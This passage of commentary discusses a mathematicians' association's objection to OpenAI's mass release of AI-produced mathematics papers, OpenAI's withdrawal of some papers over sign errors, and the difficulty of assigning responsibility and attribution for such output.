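Professional mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics in September to defend mathematics as a human activity. The association objected to the release the day after it appeared. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the association complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the simultaneous release of more than 700 documents a display of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement. An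 OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and that correcting or withdrawing manuscripts was part of an iterative process, as with any other research.

The spokesperson has a point, since mathematicians also post preprints with mistakes and fix them later. But they post them slowly enough for other people to read them. arXiv normally limits each author to two new submissions a month, so one person would need thirty years to submit 722 papers.

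OpenAI's quick withdrawals complicate DeepMind's case for human authorship, because they show that a company can admit an error without any individual having signed the paper. Attribution is harder to handle that way, because taking responsibility for a paper's citations requires someone who knows the literature well enough to notice what is missing. Feng, who works in the field, could do that for one paper. OpenAI would need people with that knowledge for each of its 372 problems.
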